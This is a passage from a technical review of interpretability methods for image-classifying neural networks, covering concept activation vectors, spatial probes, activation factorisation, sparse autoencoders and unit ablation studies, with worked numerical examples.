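where $v$ is the vector, scaled to length 1. This is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of the concept. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so slightly more "striped" would raise the score. The share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity is the TCAV score. It counts only signs, so an image with a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one with a sensitivity of 10.

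Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet and Inception V3, they found that stripes mattered for recognizing zebras and red for recognizing fire engines.

A concept activation vector has a separate weight for every unit at every position, whereas a spatial probe uses the same weight for a unit at all positions. For the last 14-by-14 maps of VGG-16, the vector has 100,352 weights and the probe has 512. The vector can therefore represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes".

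*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) showed that a learned concept vector can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. It measured the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each position. When the example images had stripes only at the edges, the vector was long at the edges and close to zero in the middle. When the stripes could be anywhere, the average over many training runs was even, though single vectors could still favour some positions. A vector for "head" trained on tightly cropped birds could likewise depend on where heads usually are in the crop. A spatial probe largely avoids this by using the same weights everywhere, although padding can still reveal where the borders are.

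The result of the test also depends on the layer. In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues could separate striped from random images with an accuracy above 96% in every layer they tried. Yet stripes appeared to raise the score for "tiger" when they tested a late layer, and appeared to have no influence when they tested earlier layers. Across six classes and 16 concepts, agreement between layers averaged 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less, so an auditor who tests one layer will sometimes reach a different conclusion than they would from another.

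### What does a successful probe show?

A probe can succeed because of its own flexibility. A linear classifier with at least as many weights as training images can almost always separate them perfectly, whatever the labels. One with 100,352 weights, trained on 60 photographs, would fit random labels with 100% accuracy. A spatial probe has only 512 weights for the 11,760 positions in the same photographs, so it can't fit a random label for every position.

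Testing on new photographs exposes memorisation, but a probe can also construct a concept that the network doesn't have. Suppose a network distinguishes 200 bird species, and researchers ask whether it represents "lives near water". A probe with 512 weights could learn which species are water birds and then classify new photographs of those species correctly. To check for this, the researchers can train a second probe on control labels, which assign each species at random to group A or group B. If the second probe does almost as well on new photographs as the first, the first probe's accuracy is little evidence that the network represents "lives near water".

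Another control is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Random filters preserve much of the colour in an image, so a probe for "red" may need no learned features. The random ResNet-50 located birds almost as well as a trained one, which suggests that a probe for "bird or background" needs this control too.

Even if the network did learn the information, it may not use it. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* trained a convolutional network to classify neurons as healthy or as having one of three Parkinson's mutations. The training images did not include the marker for dead cells. Still, a linear formula fitted to the activations of one layer predicted the rate of cell death, explaining up to 52% of its variation for one mutation. The prediction would be equally good whether the network uses signs of dying cells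 to recognise the mutation or those signs merely accompany what it does use.

The TCAV score is meant to test whether a network uses a concept, but it can be misleading when the concept's vector is similar to another concept's. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic shapes in which only triangles were red, and examined the class "striped triangles". "Red" got a high score, although the class doesn't depend on colour. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images correctly, so it probably wasn't using red. The vector for "red" had become similar to the vector for "triangle" because the two concepts occurred together in training. When every colour was equally likely for every shape, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers.

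### Directions from factorisation

Researchers can also search for directions without naming any concept first. Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann, in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, factorise the activations of VGG19's last convolutional layer. For one image, they write the activations as a table $X$ with a row for each position and a column for each unit. They then look for two smaller tables without negative numbers, $H$ and $W$, whose product is close to $X$:

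$$\min_{W,H\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-HW\rVert^2 + \gamma\lambda\big(\lVert W\rVert_1+\lVert H\rVert_1\big) + \tfrac12\gamma(1-\lambda)\big(\lVert W\rVert^2+\lVert H\rVert^2\big)$$

Each row of $W$ is a direction, and the matching column of $H$ is its map. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of two penalties that keep the numbers small and push many of them to zero.

Suppose three units have the activations (4, 2, 0) at one position, (2, 1, 0) at a second and (0, 1, 3) at a third. Two directions can reproduce all three vectors. The direction (4, 2, 0) has the map (1, 0.5, 0), and the direction (0, 1, 3) has the map (0, 0, 1). The second unit has a nonzero weight in both directions, so its own map, (2, 1, 1), mixes two patterns that the factorisation separates.

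Seven directions per image captured 95% of the variation for a set of road scenes, and five were enough for photographs of cars. Their maps formed connected blobs, although nothing in the formula favours connected maps. Shuffling the rows of $X$ would shuffle the rows of $H$ in the same way and leave the fit unchanged. The blobs must therefore come from the network's activations, which are similar at neighbouring positions partly because their receptive fields overlap heavily. An untrained network would probably produce some blobs too.

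Because Kolouri and colleagues factorise each image separately, a direction in one photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next. They cut out the patch under each blob and sort the patches into clusters. Some clusters contained mostly one kind of part or object, such as car wheels, legs or hats. Adding the clusters to the network's own features lowered its classification error by 42.5% on average. This shows that the clusters carry useful information, but the evidence that each cluster consistently represents the same part consists of example patches.

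### Sparse autoencoders on convolutional networks

A sparse autoencoder learns one set of directions, or features, for all images, and usually has more of them than the layer has units. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the standard form. For the list $x$ of all units' activations at one position, the autoencoder computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

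and training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, and the second penalises the total activation of the features. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works like a spatial probe trained without labels, so every feature has a map.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the early layers of a convolutional network from 2014. Earlier researchers had found units that each detect curves in a range of orientations, but some orientations had no unit. The autoencoder's features filled several of these gaps. The autoencoder also split a unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations. Most of the unit's activation came from three features, two that each responded to one orientation and one that still responded to both. In autoencoders with a stronger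 sparsity penalty, the mixed feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the mixture was partly a flaw of the first autoencoder.

InceptionV1 divides most layers into branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first trained an autoencoder on only one branch of a layer, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. In a later autoencoder for the whole layer, no feature lay entirely in the 5-by-5 branch, and the most specialised one had about 80% of its positive weight there. These features are therefore spread over units with different receptive fields. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) continued this work with autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features active at a time, which leaves fewer features that never activate.

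The 2026 study of neurons with Parkinson's mutations also trained an autoencoder on its network's activations. Some units in the network responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two kinds of cell structure, while some of the autoencoder's features marked only one structure, such as the envelopes of cell nuclei. The features' example maps look much cleaner than the units' maps, but they come from an autoencoder with a strong sparsity penalty, whose reconstruction missed 72% of the variance in the activations. Another autoencoder of the same size with a weaker penalty missed only 24% but used about 13 features at a time instead of three. The sparser features still preserved most of the information about the mutations. A linear classifier reached 88.2% accuracy with them, compared with 90.3% with the original activations.

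Both studies use examples to show cleaner features, but the examples don't establish that the features' maps are more compact or consistent than the units' maps. Sparsity can improve a compactness score just by removing faint background. If an autoencoder subtracted 0.1 before its ReLU step, the earlier example map with a single peak and a background of 0.05 would keep only the peak, and its spread would fall from about 4.9 to 0. A fair comparison would subtract a similar amount from the units' maps, then score both sets of maps on photographs with annotated parts.

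Neither autoencoder has a penalty that links neighbouring positions. Gorton's training data mixes single positions from many images, so the autoencoder has no information about which positions were neighbours. The 2026 autoencoder gives more weight to reconstruction errors where the network's activations are strong, but it also treats each position separately. The spatial autoencoder described among the selection methods raised coherence within labelled regions, but in a transformer rather than a convolutional network.

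Compact maps may also be the wrong goal for some features. Nuclear envelopes, for example, are rings, and an image of many cells contains many of them, so an accurate map of them wouldn't be compact. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports features in vision models whose activation isn't localised at all, and warns that the images that activate them most may not explain them.

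Learned directions depend on choices in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a sparse autoencoder doesn't reveal a unique set of features, and *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* reports that the features' interpretability can vary between training runs. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), autoencoders tend to split a continuous concept among many partly redundant features. Curve orientation may be such a concept. If so, the number of "missing" curve detectors depends on how finely the autoencoder divides the range of orientations.

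*Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) builds sparsity into a convolutional network, so the sparse features are part of the network's computation and don't need to be fitted afterwards. The paper argues that an autoencoder has too few layers to turn dense activations into a few sparse ones accurately.

### Does the network use its selective units?

Ablation tests use more directly than a probe. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to the network than other units. They average each unit's map to a single number per image and compute

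$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activity on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activity on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on storks and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's overall loss on test images rose.

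Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. In a convolutional network for small photographs, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. There was no clear relationship in later layers or in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity for classes, and they note that they didn't test units selective for features. Their measure also doesn't account for where in the image a unit responds, so the result doesn't apply directly to coherent units.

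Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but measured accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of scenes, unit 115 of the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally large classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points, which is only 0.14 points overall.

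Removing a single unit caused a loss of over 10 points in some class for more than half of the units in that layer. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat. Suppose removing a unit turned correct answers wrong on a random 2% of all images and wrong answers right on another 2%. With 200 test images per class, the worst class would still lose about 4 points by chance. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, it would lose about 9. The losses for the bed and waterfall units are far larger, and the most affected scenes are ones in which beds or waterfalls matter.

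Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which controls for this chance effect. Doing so reduced accuracy in the worst-affected class less than removing single units did. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that selective units matter less to overall accuracy, but they also found that these units matter more to the class that depends on them most. A unit's match with a labelled concept also predicted the loss in the worst-affected class, though less well than its class selectivity did.

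In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from a 512-unit layer of another scene classifier. The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%, and at classifying scenes into all 365 categories.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
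| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing the four most important units lowered accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0%. On average across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. Accuracy on a class therefore depends on a small group of the layer's units. The units that were important to many classes matched labelled concepts best. This makes sense for scenes, since a unit for trees or beds can help to recognise several of them.

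A unit can be useful even if removing it changes nothing. If two units both detect beds, either one may be enough, so the network's output may change only when both are removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that several units can represent the same features, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that this redundancy can make ablations of single units misleading.

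Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop selective units, because the rest of the network was trained alongside them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an alternative by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term that discourages selectivity to the training loss. In a follow-up study, networks with less selective units were more robust to natural corruptions of the images. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), promoting selectivity instead made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, and selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs of training. Researchers could test spatial coherence similarly by training one network with a coherence loss and another with a loss that penalises compact maps.

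### Ablating units that were trained to be coherent

Morcos, Zhou, Bau and their colleagues all ablated units in networks trained without a coherence loss. The nearest evidence on coherent units comes from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, who also used no coherence loss. They found that units with a large effect on an object's score more often responded to that object's parts. *BEAN* trains the neurons in a network's last layer to form groups, then removes one group at a time and records the effect on each class of handwritten digits. Its loss concerns connections between neurons rather than positions in an image.

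The interpretable CNN would be a good subject for such an experiment. Researchers could remove each of its units in turn, measure the drop in performance for each category, and do the same with an ordinary network. A larger drop in the interpretable network might not come from its compact maps, because the filter loss also assigns every unit to one category. Testing the versions with masks but no filter loss would help separate the two effects.

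Ablation can also be limited to part of a map. Zeroing only the bright patch, and then only the rest of the map, would show whether the network relies on the activation that people look at. Even the interpretable CNN's units had much of their activation away from the peak before masking, and an ordinary network's units may well have as much. If removing the activation outside the patch changes the predictions as much as removing the patch does, a name that describes only the patch leaves out much of what the unit contributes.

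### Units or directions?

Units need no fitting, so two auditors who read their maps from the same network will get the same maps. Units are also steps in the computation, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Removing units has a larger effect than removing random directions, and *Network Dissection* found fewer concept detectors after rotating the maps. Both results suggest that the network depends on this division into units.

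Random directions are weak competitors, however. A direction from a probe or an autoencoder can gather a concept that the network has spread over many units, and can leave out the other things to which those units respond. The ablation test also works for directions. If $v$ has length 1, removing its share from the activations $a$ at one position gives

$$a' = a - (a\cdot v)\,v$$

If $v$ is (1, 0), removing it sets the first unit to zero, which is an ordinary ablation. If $a$ is (3, 1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), the result is (1.44, −1.08). A ReLU never outputs a negative value, so the later layers would receive an input unlike any they received in training. Some of the damage could come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the concept, and removing random directions of the same kind would show how much.

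Auditors can also use each approach to check the other. Suppose a unit's maps always mark the bird's head. A spatial probe for "head" trained on the whole layer shows how much better the layer locates heads than the unit alone. A second probe, trained without that unit, shows how well the other units locate them. If the second probe does as well as the first on new photographs, the layer holds the information redundantly, and ablating the head unit alone may have little effect even if the network relies on heads.
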